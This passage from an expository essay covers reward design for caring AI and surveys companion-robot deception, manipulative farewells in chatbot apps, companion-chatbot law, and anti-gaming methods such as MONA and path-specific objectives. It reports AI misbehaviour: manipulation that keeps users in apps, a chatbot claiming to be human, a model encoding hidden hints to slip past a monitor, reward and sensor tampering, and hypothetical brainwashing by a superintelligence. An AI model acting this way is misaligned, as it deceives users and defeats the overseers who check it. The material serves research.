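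Nina has less power over Leo than it first appears. He can't resist her at all, so they seem to be a counterexample to the view that restraint depends on equal power, and Thomas and colleagues even treat inequality as part of what distinguishes care from friendship. But Leo's grandparents, doctor and neighbours would notice if he was always drowsy, and in 15 years he will be able to leave and never ring her. Parents are powerful only inside the home, so a machine more powerful than everyone around it would be in a position that no parent has been in.

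Another commenter asked Turner to imagine becoming far more intelligent than the brother, who is willing to trust Turner's advice but can no longer follow the reasoning behind it. Even a loving and honest adviser would then be making the brother's decisions for him, because the brother wouldn't understand the advice well enough to object to it.

### Byrnes's argument with himself

In the 2026 *Notes*, Byrnes sets out this disagreement as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

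The pessimist thinks people behave well partly because they might get caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and the shame of it. This deters him only while discovery seems possible. A superintelligent machine could think of lies that nobody could ever detect, and then nothing would stop it from telling them. If it wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more.

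The optimist replies that people also care about the opinions of those who can't catch them, such as Jesus or a cartoon character, and that nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. Fear of discovery also doesn't fit the details of Byrnes's honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public, which does annoy them. Pride in being honest and correct matters more to Byrnes.

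The pessimist isn't persuaded that pride can last by itself, because people who lose all social contact tend to become unstable, as do people with unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. But he is weak evidence for a general rule, since he is only one leader, he never had absolute power, and people still argue about his record. Byrnes ends up thinking that motives such as honesty can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

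They then argue about whether sympathy would win in the end. The pessimist imagines a machine that wants universal bliss and also wants to respect social norms. Without ever breaking a norm, it might gradually shift the norms until people accepted bliss. The optimist expects the machine's better motives to lead it to notice the pattern and object. The pessimist points out that human culture has drifted a long way with barely any forethought. The optimist replies that a single machine in charge could plan ahead, which a whole culture can't do.

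The optimist points out that people are reluctant to force others into experience machines. The pessimist accepts this only for the short term, and thinks human societies may well drift towards maximum pleasure too, given enough time. People's everyday restraint can't settle this, because it only shows how they act within a lifetime and under the norms they grew up with.

The optimist also argues that a moderate level of Sympathy Reward should do some good without overriding everything else, since an overwhelming level would make the machine pursue only bliss and a level near zero would have no effect. Byrnes accepts that finding the right level is an open problem, and concludes that sympathy could win in practice but doesn't have to.

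The pessimist says this argument isn't conclusive, and the Lunar Lander example shows why. A tiny increase in the weight on the pilot's options changed the copilot from landing at once to never landing, and no weight in between made it stay in the air for a while and then land. A balance between sympathy and approval could shift just as suddenly, and parents have tested it only with the drugs and power available to them.

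## Deception and paternalism by care and companion robots

Companies already sell machines that keep people company, calm them down or remind them to take their medicine. Few of these machines have a prosocial reward. Usually the company tracks a number its customers pay to improve, such as how agitated a care home's residents are or how many subscribers renew, and adjusts the product until the number improves. The company therefore does most of the trial and error, rather than the machine. But the number is still a proxy for someone's good, and the company can game it just as an agent could.

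### What the machines are tuned for

| Product | Example | What its makers mainly tune it for | A tempting shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotic pet for people with dementia | PARO, a furry robotic seal | Calm and engagement | Letting people think it is alive |
| Talking companion for older people living alone | ElliQ, a tabletop device that starts conversations | Regular use and less loneliness | Taking the place of visitors |
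| Medication reminder | Talking pill dispensers and small robots | Doses taken on time | Wearing down people who refuse |
| Companion chatbot | Replika, Character.ai | Time in the app and renewals | Making it hard to leave |

PARO, a robotic seal, comes closest to having a prosocial reward. According to its makers, it tends to repeat whatever it did just before someone stroked it and avoid whatever it did just before someone hit it. This is a crude reward for approval, but PARO can only squeak, blink and move its head and flippers, so it has few ways to win approval dishonestly.

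*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes how the companion chatbot app Chai used its customers' chats to train a program that predicts which replies keep people talking. The app then generated several candidate replies and sent the one the program scored highest (best-of-n selection). Conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30%. Unlike a learned reward for happiness, Chai's score would respond to a user's misery only if it made the user type less.

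### How much they help

Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested PARO, a robotic seal, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some had 15 minutes with the seal three times a week for ten weeks, some had the same seal switched off, and the rest had their usual care. On video, people with the working seal talked more and looked at it more than those with the switched-off one. They also showed more pleasure and less agitation than those who had usual care. But the three groups did not differ on a standard questionnaire about agitation. The switched-off seal also made people's faces less blank, so some of the benefit seems to come from having something soft to hold.

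The evidence for talking companions is weaker. New York's Office for the Aging, which began giving ElliQ to older residents in 2022, later announced a 95% reduction in loneliness among users. The office had no comparison group, and people who accept a talking device and keep it are likely to be the ones who enjoy it.

Elizabeth Broadbent and colleagues (2018) tested a reminder robot in a trial of 60 people with a chronic lung disease, half of whom took a robot home for four months. Those with a robot took 48.5% of their inhaler doses, compared with 29.5% for the others, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations. The two groups went into hospital about equally often. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on hospital stays, but it illustrates how a robot can improve the number it is tuned for, such as doses taken, without giving patients what they want from it, such as fewer hospital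 stays.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that talking to companion chatbots can make people less lonely in the short term, largely because they feel heard. It draws on an earlier experiment in which 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day over a week. But in a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran in 2025, the heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round.

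### Is a robotic seal a lie?

*In the Hands of Machines?* (Robert and Linda Sparrow, 2006) argues that because robots feel nothing for anyone, they cannot give older people real care or companionship. Believing that a robot cares may make someone happier, but people want to be cared about, not merely to believe they are. The Sparrows call it unethical to replace human company with an imitation, and expect care homes short of money to do so anyway.

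The argument does not apply to a resident who knows that PARO is a toy and likes it. But care homes bought the seal mainly for people with dementia, who are the least able to keep that fact in mind. Moyle's trial is also relevant because, if a switched-off toy already gives people part of the comfort, a more convincing illusion has less to add.

*Granny and the Robots* (Amanda and Noel Sharkey, 2012) lists deception among the dangers, along with less human contact and the loss of privacy and liberty. It also describes possible benefits, such as giving residents and visitors something to talk about. In a 2021 article, the Sharkeys argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody meant it to, because people readily attribute feelings to anything with big eyes that turns towards them. They would therefore ask what harm the false belief does and who is responsible, rather than whether anyone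 intended it.

Andreas Matthias takes a more permissive view in *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015). He argues that a robot's lie is wrong when it damages a patient's trust or autonomy, and he sets out four conditions meant to protect both. He considers a lie that meets these conditions permissible and sometimes even called for.

A single verdict on robot deception may be too coarse anyway. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), John Danaher separates three kinds:

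- External state deception: the robot gives a false impression of the outside world, for instance by telling Ruth that her appeal has gone in.
- Superficial state deception: the robot appears to have a feeling or ability that it lacks, as when a seal seems to enjoy a cuddle.
- Hidden state deception: the robot conceals an ability that it has, such as a camera that still records after its head turns away.

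Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind and compares it to betrayal. He doubts that superficial state deception is deception at all, because he thinks people can judge another's feelings only by consistent outward behaviour.

A machine's false claim about its own nature can lead to serious harm. Scott and Gillibrand (2026), the two senators who lead the US Senate's committee on ageing, describe a 2025 case in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission. An AI companion repeatedly assured Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey who had impaired thinking after a stroke, that it was a real person and gave him an address. He was fatally injured on the way there. Danaher's doubt about superficial deception doesn't cover this case well, because it concerns whether a robot that always behaves affectionately is lying about its affection, whereas this chatbot made a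 false statement that anyone could have checked by going to the address.

### Which lies people accept

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, turned Danaher's three kinds of deception into short stories and asked people to judge them. Almost 500 people took part, according to George Mason University's *George Mason PhD student looks at deception and human-robot interactions* (2025). In one story, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon. In another, a cleaning robot secretly films the person whose house it cleans. In the third, a robot working in a shop says that moving furniture hurts, so a manager gives the job to somebody else.

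Participants gave the most approval to the lie about the husband, often because it spared the woman pain, and the least to the secret filming. They mostly disapproved of the robot that pretended to be in pain, although Danaher would hesitate to call that deception.

The stories differ in the robot's apparent motive as well as in the kind of deception. One lie comforts someone, one hides spying and one gets out of work, so people may have been judging the motive. Stories about a comforting robot that hid its camera, or a spying robot that lied about the weather, would help to separate the effect of the motive from that of the kind of deception. The participants also judged lies told to someone else, such as the woman waiting for her husband, rather than lies told to them.

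Approval of these lies is also hard to turn into a reward. Human carers tell similar lies to people with dementia, but good carers first consider whether the person would be better off at that moment hearing the truth or talking about the wedding. An agent rewarded for keeping residents calm would learn that the story about the husband calms them. It would have no reason to tell the story only to people who can no longer take in the truth, or to avoid telling it to a newly bereaved resident.

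### When users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues looked for manipulation when people try to leave a companion app. Many users say goodbye before they close the app, as they would to a friend. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations from two real services and the week-long loneliness experiment contained a farewell, and more than half of the longest ones did. A company that wants people to stay can therefore tell when its most engaged users are about to leave.

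They tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish, a wellness app. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and then said goodbye. The researchers recorded 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand. (The paper's summary calls these "real farewells", but the apps were real and the users were not.)

PolyBuzz answered 59% of farewells with some form of emotional manipulation, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. The average for these five is 37.4%, the figure that news reports usually quote. Flourish did this in none of 200 farewells, so its true rate is probably below 1.5%. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%.

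De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the messages work by having 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of the types of message the apps had used. In a separate survey, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the farewell | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time people stayed | Intention to stop using the app |
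| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say before the user goes | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Begs, because it exists only for the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. In 3% of manipulative replies, the apps used a sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. The experiment did not include this tactic.

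All five messages kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The paper's headline increase of up to 14 times seems to refer to the number of messages people sent, which rose from 0.23 to 3.60 when Jessie had one more thing to say. People also stayed 82 seconds longer in that case. The effect on one evening is small, but an app can repeat it every night.

The statistical analysis suggested that people stayed out of curiosity when Jessie hinted at a secret, and out of anger in the other cases, where they typed a few sharp words and left. Enjoyment didn't keep them there. Of 250 people who replied after one of these messages, about 75% repeated that they wanted to go, and 43% were polite about it. After reading that Jessie was holding their arm, one person offered to come back after eight in the evening. An engagement metric would count all of this as success.

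The last two columns suggest what a company would end up with if it rewarded a chatbot for time and penalised it for driving customers away. Suppose each extra second earns one point and each extra point of intention to quit costs two. Begging and arm-grabbing then score worse than an ordinary goodbye, but the hint of a secret still scores more than 80. A heavier penalty only increases its lead, because readers were no more inclined to quit over it than over a neutral goodbye. They did rate it as more manipulative. They just didn't mind enough to leave. (The columns come from different groups of people, so the sum is only a sketch.)

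In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't depend on a deep attachment. None of the experiments followed people for months, so they can't show how begging affects someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

The audit also doesn't show that anyone trained the apps to do this. Language models learn from fiction full of jealous lovers, and several of the apps offer characters that users wrote, some presumably meant to be possessive. Chai has described rewarding its chatbot for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of clinging goodbyes among the five manipulative apps. Chai may have changed its method by 2025, but its result suggests that rewarding engagement doesn't always produce clinging goodbyes, and Flourish shows that an app can avoid them.

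### A robot that decides when to report a refusal

Medication reminders raise the problem of paternalism because people sometimes refuse their pills. Someone may come to harm if a robot accepts every refusal, but reporting every refusal to a nurse leaves the person little privacy or freedom.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a robot to handle this choice. As they explain in a 2010 article for Scientific American, they gave it an ethical principle that determines how often to remind a patient and when to alert someone such as a doctor. A program worked out the principle from example cases in which ethicists agreed on the right answer.

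The robot scores each possible action on several duties and compares actions in pairs. If $d_i(a)$ is the score of action $a$ on duty $i$, the robot prefers $a$ to $b$ when, for at least one clause $k$ of the principle,

$$d_i(a) - d_i(b) \ge m_{k,i} \quad \text{for every duty } i$$

The numbers $m_{k,i}$ are the limits the program learned. For example, a limit of −1 on autonomy means that this clause never justifies an action more than one point worse for the patient's autonomy.

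Internet2 (2017) hosts slides on a later version of the robot that give the scores when a reminder is due. Three further duties, concerning harm, lack of interaction and immobility, score zero for every action at that point.

| Action | Keeping commitments | Staying charged and ready | Good to the patient | Autonomy | Plain sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recharge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
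| Remind the patient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Talk with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The robot reminds the patient. Adding up the scores would not have singled out this action, since reminding, recharging and looking for a task all total −1. Reminding is two points better than recharging on commitments and two points worse on readiness. Under the principle, this trade-off is acceptable.

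Now suppose that Ruth takes a heart drug and refuses it at noon. In the Andersons' earlier version, a doctor enters the greatest harm that missing a drug could do and how many hours that would take, and likewise for the benefit she would lose. The robot then raises the estimated harm as time passes. One simple way to do this is

$$h(t) = H\,\frac{t}{T}$$

where $H$ is the greatest harm and $T$ is the time it takes to arrive. With invented numbers, let $H$ be 2 and $T$ be eight hours, and suppose the principle permits a two-point loss of autonomy to prevent at least one point of harm. The robot keeps reminding Ruth and notifies the nurse at four o'clock. For a milder drug with $H = 1$ and $T = 12$, it waits until midnight. For a vitamin pill with $H = 0$, it never tells anyone.

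A robot rewarded for the number of doses taken would treat all three pills alike. It would also gain from nagging Ruth until she gave in, or from crushing the tablet into her yoghurt, as some carers do. The Andersons' robot can do neither. It chooses from a short list of actions, its principle doesn't change while it works, and its strongest action is to fetch a person, who can then ask Ruth what is wrong.

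The formula doesn't account for Ruth's reasons for refusing her pills. She may have forgotten that she has a heart condition, or she may have noticed that the pills make her too dizzy to visit her sister and decided that they aren't worth it. A competent adult may refuse treatment for a reason like the second, but the robot would report the refusal at four o'clock in either case. The formula lets a fixed amount of harm outweigh autonomy, so it is open to the same objections as any rule that puts a fixed value on being allowed to choose.

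The people who enter the numbers can game the robot's rule, even though the robot itself can't. A care home that fears lawsuits could enter the maximum harm for every drug. The robot would then report almost every refusal within hours while appearing to weigh each one.

### The law in December 2026

New York was the first US state to regulate AI companions, with a law that took effect on 5 November 2025. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* prohibits anyone from offering an AI companion without a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. Companies must also tell users that they are talking to an AI. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The law protects adults as well as children, but it doesn't forbid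 companions from pleading with users.

The California Legislature followed with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. It requires a similar crisis procedure and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Companies must tell adults that the chatbot is artificial only if "a reasonable person" would otherwise take it for a human. That standard protects people like Wongbandue poorly, because a stroke or dementia can lead someone to believe a chatbot is human when a reasonable person would not. Companies must always tell users they know to be minors that the chatbot is artificial, and must suggest a break at least every three hours.

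A second Californian law will replace those rules for minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and it bears the name of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after getting tips from ChatGPT, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports. The full text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From 1 July 2027, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from doing any of the following to a child:

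- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using flattery out of proportion to the context
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going

By default, a child can use a companion for up to an hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. If there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the text requires a company either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, which is stricter than what the text requires.

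The list covers much of what De Freitas and colleagues found. A companion that pleads that it exists only for the user would break at least one of these rules. It is less clear whether "One more thing before you go", the most effective message, would break any. Because Ruth is an adult, the rules protect her only if the company chooses not to determine its users' ages, in which case it must apply the children's rules to everybody.

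Lawmakers twice considered restricting the aim behind such behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. BillTrack50's *Companion chatbots* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the 2025 bill would have kept companies from using unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use. A draft of the 2026 bill, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), defined sycophancy as validating what a user wants with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement. Neither clause survived. Courts can examine outputs more easily than a training objective, but a chatbot may respond to a list of banned outputs by switching to others, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did when they blocked one form of deception and it turned to a gentler one.

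The European Union's AI Act is broader. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, if they distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban protects adults and doesn't depend on a list of phrases. But a regulator would struggle to show significant harm from 82 extra seconds of conversation, even if the app gains them every night. Since August 2026, the Act has also required companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) notes that Italy had already fined Replika's maker €5 million under privacy law.

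The United States has no comparable federal law on companions. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, focusing on children and teenagers. Lennett (2025) explains in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* that the agency ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to answer questions under a power that lets it study an industry without bringing a case. The orders grouped together everyone aged 25 or over. In February 2026 Scott and Gillibrand asked the FTC to look separately at older and disabled people, who are more likely to be isolated and, in some cases, easier to deceive.

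Character.AI has since gone bankrupt. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect its users in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, and the states fear a buyer could lift those restrictions. A buyer might also acquire years of private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, which reveal far more than the hints Williams and colleagues' chatbot used to pick its targets.

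## Designs meant to prevent the gaming

California's rules list things that a companion chatbot may not say to a child. Engineers can also change what the machine gains by saying them. Two such designs, described earlier, are to maximise the reward only softly and to keep the machine unsure enough of people's wishes that it asks before acting. Other designs try to remove the gain from manipulation.

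### Giving no credit for what passes through a person's mind

The scam story raises the smile count only because it changes what Ruth believes. If the assistant earned no credit for smiles that came about through her beliefs, it would have no reason to tell the story.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop this idea for what they call delicate parts of the world. A person's political beliefs are one example. It is hard to write down a reward for having the right ones, and an agent that sets out to change them can do a lot of damage. In simplified form, their agent picks the action $a$ that maximises

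$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

Here $Z$ is the delicate part and $\bar a$ is a default action, such as doing nothing. The agent calculates its reward as if the action had all its usual effects except those on $Z$, which stays as it would have been under the default.

The table applies this to the invented smile counts from Ruth's kitchen, with her beliefs as the delicate part. Suppose four of the phone call's five extra hours come from hearing the good news, and the fifth comes from a warmer house, because the pension automatically tops up her heating meter.

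| What the assistant does | True welfare | Ordinary reward | Reward with her beliefs held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plays her favourite records | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Phones the pension office with her | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Tells her the letter is a scam | −3 | 6 | 0 |
| Drugs her tea | −9 | 9 | 9 |
| Holds a photograph up to the camera | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The lie now scores lowest, as intended. But the phone call now scores less than the records, because most of its benefit also came through Ruth's beliefs. The tea and the photograph keep their scores because neither depends on her beliefs. The company could declare her feelings delicate too, which would lower the tea's score, but then almost nothing the assistant did for her would produce a smile that counted toward its score.

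Another drawback is that an assistant with no reason to change Ruth's beliefs also has no reason to correct them. If a neighbour wrongly tells her that the letter is a scam, the assistant gains nothing by telling her the truth.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a tiny world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short way is worth 10 and the long way 1, but a person is standing on the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay put, so it goes the long way. If it knocks the person in by accident, though, it takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what we want, since an agent should adapt to events. But the method only removes the motive to push and gives the agent no reason to pull the person out.

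They also simulated a content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, and assumed that users grow fonder of whatever it shows them. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in their tastes without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing users the same topics.

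The method therefore also requires what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, which means that effects that nobody is aiming for must be unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already hear arguments from many directions. Ruth's may be less stable, because she talks to her assistant all day and to few other people.

### What would have happened without the assistant

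To hold Ruth's beliefs fixed, the assistant needs a baseline for them. Designers could simulate how her beliefs would have developed under a trustworthy default policy, apply a rule for how such beliefs usually change, or use her current beliefs. In the recommender test, all three slowed the drift by similar amounts, with the simulated default doing slightly better.

The comparison is much harder outside a simulator. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't identify these effects over more than one step. Nobody can observe both Ruth's circumstances with her assistant and the beliefs she would have had without it. After ten years, any estimate of those beliefs is mostly guesswork.

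Other designs compare the world with a default state and penalise the agent for the difference. In relative reachability, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, an agent loses reward for each state that it makes less reachable than it would be from the default state. The assistant would lose reward for burning the letter from the pension office, because the letter can't be restored. It might lose none for locking Ruth's front door for the evening, because it can unlock the door again. The penalty guards against permanent damage, but the assistant can do many things to Ruth that are reversible and still wrong.

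The choice of default can also create new bad incentives. In one test in *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, an agent must take a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. Some penalties that compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted led to offsetting, where the agent takes the vase off the belt and then puts it back. An assistant with such a penalty might win back Ruth's pension and then cancel it, because she would have had no pension without the assistant.

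Comparing with the starting state, or with doing nothing from the present step onwards, removed that incentive in the vase test. But the starting-state comparison also penalizes the assistant if Ruth takes up gardening unprompted, so the assistant could gain by discouraging her.

### Treating reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that does not know how much each state of the world is really worth. The agent treats reward as evidence about that worth rather than as its goal.

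This alone changes nothing, because an agent can falsify evidence. Suppose a chess program assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth +1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. It could lose on purpose and alter its sensor to report +1. It would then conclude from the false report that losing had been worth +1 all along, so it gives the plan an expected value of 1.

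Everitt and Hutter block this by having the agent keep two predictions. $B(r \mid s)$ is the chance that it will observe reward $r$ in state $s$. $C(r \mid s)$ is the chance that the state is really worth $r$, given what the agent currently believes about value. The agent may take an action only if, for every state the action might lead to,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every } r$$

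With the sensor fixed to report +1, the program is certain to observe +1 after a loss, but it assigns only a one-third probability to a loss being worth +1. These probabilities differ, so the constraint forbids the plan. Everitt and Hutter prove that, among the permitted actions, the agent maximises the expected value of the outcome under its current beliefs. Under those beliefs, losing is worth $\tfrac23 \times (-1) + \tfrac13 \times 1 = -\tfrac13$, so the program prefers the neutral position.

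The same reasoning would stop Ruth's assistant from holding a photograph up to the camera. The assistant would be sure that the camera would detect a smile, but not that the evening was going well. The main attraction of the approach is that nobody would have to list photographs as a forbidden trick.

Everitt and Hutter compared an ordinary agent with a constrained one in a world with 20 states, some of which had reversed or stuck sensors. The ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with accurate sensors.

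The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also assumes that the two predictions agree wherever the sensor is accurate, and that the person giving the reward judges correctly. Real predictions never match exactly, so an assistant that applied the rule strictly might be unable to act. Everitt and Hutter leave open how closely the predictions must match.

The constraint might or might not stop the drugged tea. If the assistant doubts that drugged contentment is worth much, it expects a higher reward than the state deserves, so the constraint forbids the tea. But if it formed its beliefs in homes where contented people were always doing well, it may think that a contented Ruth is doing well too. It then expects a high reward and thinks the state deserves it, so the constraint allows the tea.

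### Approving one step at a time

Some schemes pay off only if the agent prepares for them. The assistant might spend May discouraging visits from Ruth's sister, so that nobody contradicts the story it tells in June. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method that takes away the reason for the preparation. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises only

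$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training gives the agent no credit in May for what it earns in June. Putting off the sister pays only if the overseer, judging in May, thinks it is a good idea.

In one test, a language model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the first model learned to hint at nationality through tone instead of mentioning it. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the hint to make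 its decision. Models trained with MONA made decisions that didn't depend on nationality.

In another experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial test cases. Training with MONA led to lower measured rewards but better code, judged by tests that were not part of the reward.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. When the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and based approval on how well the copy did, the hidden hints came back. The overseer therefore has to predict whether a step is wise without checking how it turned out. But an agent trained this way won't learn good plans if the overseer can't see why they are good.

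MONA doesn't prevent gaming that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't fix sycophancy, and that the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. So MONA could stop the assistant from isolating Ruth in preparation for a lie, but not from telling her a comforting lie that earns approval immediately. Its short horizon would also remove the reason to convert Bob to conspiracy theories, unless the overseer approved of doing so.

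Results also depend on how good the overseer is. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) returned to a third test, in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. In the original data, agents given ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. With a perfect overseer, they never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with programs that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. With the best of these, the agent also never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have avoided cheating only because it had learned very little. We can't tell from this result whether a learned overseer is safe.

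### Does it help if the reward has a ceiling?

Much of the fear about happiness rewards concerns extremes, such as a universe full of bliss. Capping the reward removes an agent's reason to go that far. If the smile counter stopped at five extra hours a week, the phone call, the lie, the tea and the photograph would all earn 5. The tea would lose its advantage, but the assistant would still have no reason to prefer the phone call, and holding up a photograph is less work.

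Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether a cap protects a reward from tampering. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had three needs, for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors. The needs grew over time, and relieving them earned an intrinsic reward:

$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}, \qquad D = \sum_k h_k^2$$

where $h_k$ is the strength of need $k$, between 0 and 1. All three needs start at 0.5, so $D$ starts at 0.75. When we add up the rewards over an episode, the terms in the middle cancel and leave the first $D$ minus the last one. The agent can therefore never collect more than 0.75, whatever it does.

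Some agents had an extra action that reset all their needs to zero. They learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without the action. In a second task, they learned in none of 20 runs, while agents without the action learned in all 20.

These agents earned less reward than they could have. On every layout that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by using the reset once or twice and also reaching the goal, nearly double the most it could earn without reaching the goal. All but one of the 80 agents had reached the goal at least once by chance, but none learned to do it reliably. They kept acting almost at random while the resets kept their needs low. Metoyer suspects that the frequent reward for relief kept the agents from learning from the rare reward for reaching the goal, but didn't test this.

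So the size of a reward is a poor guide to the damage gaming it can do. In one comparison, 11 of 20 agents learned the task without the intrinsic reward, and all 20 learned it with the reward but no reset. When the reset was available, only one did. The reward helped a great deal when it was secure, but was worse than no intrinsic reward once the agent could obtain it on its own.

Penalising the reset solved the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per use, 3 of 20 agents learned the task, and at 0.1 all of them did. But the experiment had a separate button for tampering, so Metoyer knew exactly when to apply the penalty. The company would have to recognise a lie or a drugged cup of tea before it could penalise one. These agents were also relieving their own needs, not Ruth's, and Metoyer used one learning algorithm on two simple tasks.

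### Mixing sympathy with approval and pride

Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward could restrain Sympathy Reward in a machine, as it seems to in people. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes sketches how to build both. The AI would learn about human emotions partly by watching a lot of video, and programmers might find and label the concepts it had formed. It would then talk with real people and find their reactions rewarding. Programmers could use video classifiers to control whose approval counted.

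The AI could learn the wrong thing from that approval. Suppose the company chooses a nurse whom Ruth trusts. The nurse approves when the assistant is honest, but also when it only seems honest. Byrnes expects an AI to learn "coming across as honest" before it learns honesty, because how it comes across predicts her immediate reaction. It might then lie and cheat to keep her good opinion. Rewarding eventual rather than immediate approval could be worse, because that gives a powerful AI a reason to brainwash people.

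Byrnes therefore prefers pride that doesn't start from a particular person's approval. For example, a man who loves the taste of wine tends to admire other wine enthusiasts. He then becomes proud of being a connoisseur because they would think well of him for it. Byrnes thinks that someone who hates being confused and enjoys working things out may similarly come to take pride in being clear and honest with others. An assistant with that kind of pride would tell Ruth that her appeal had failed even if she would rather not hear it.

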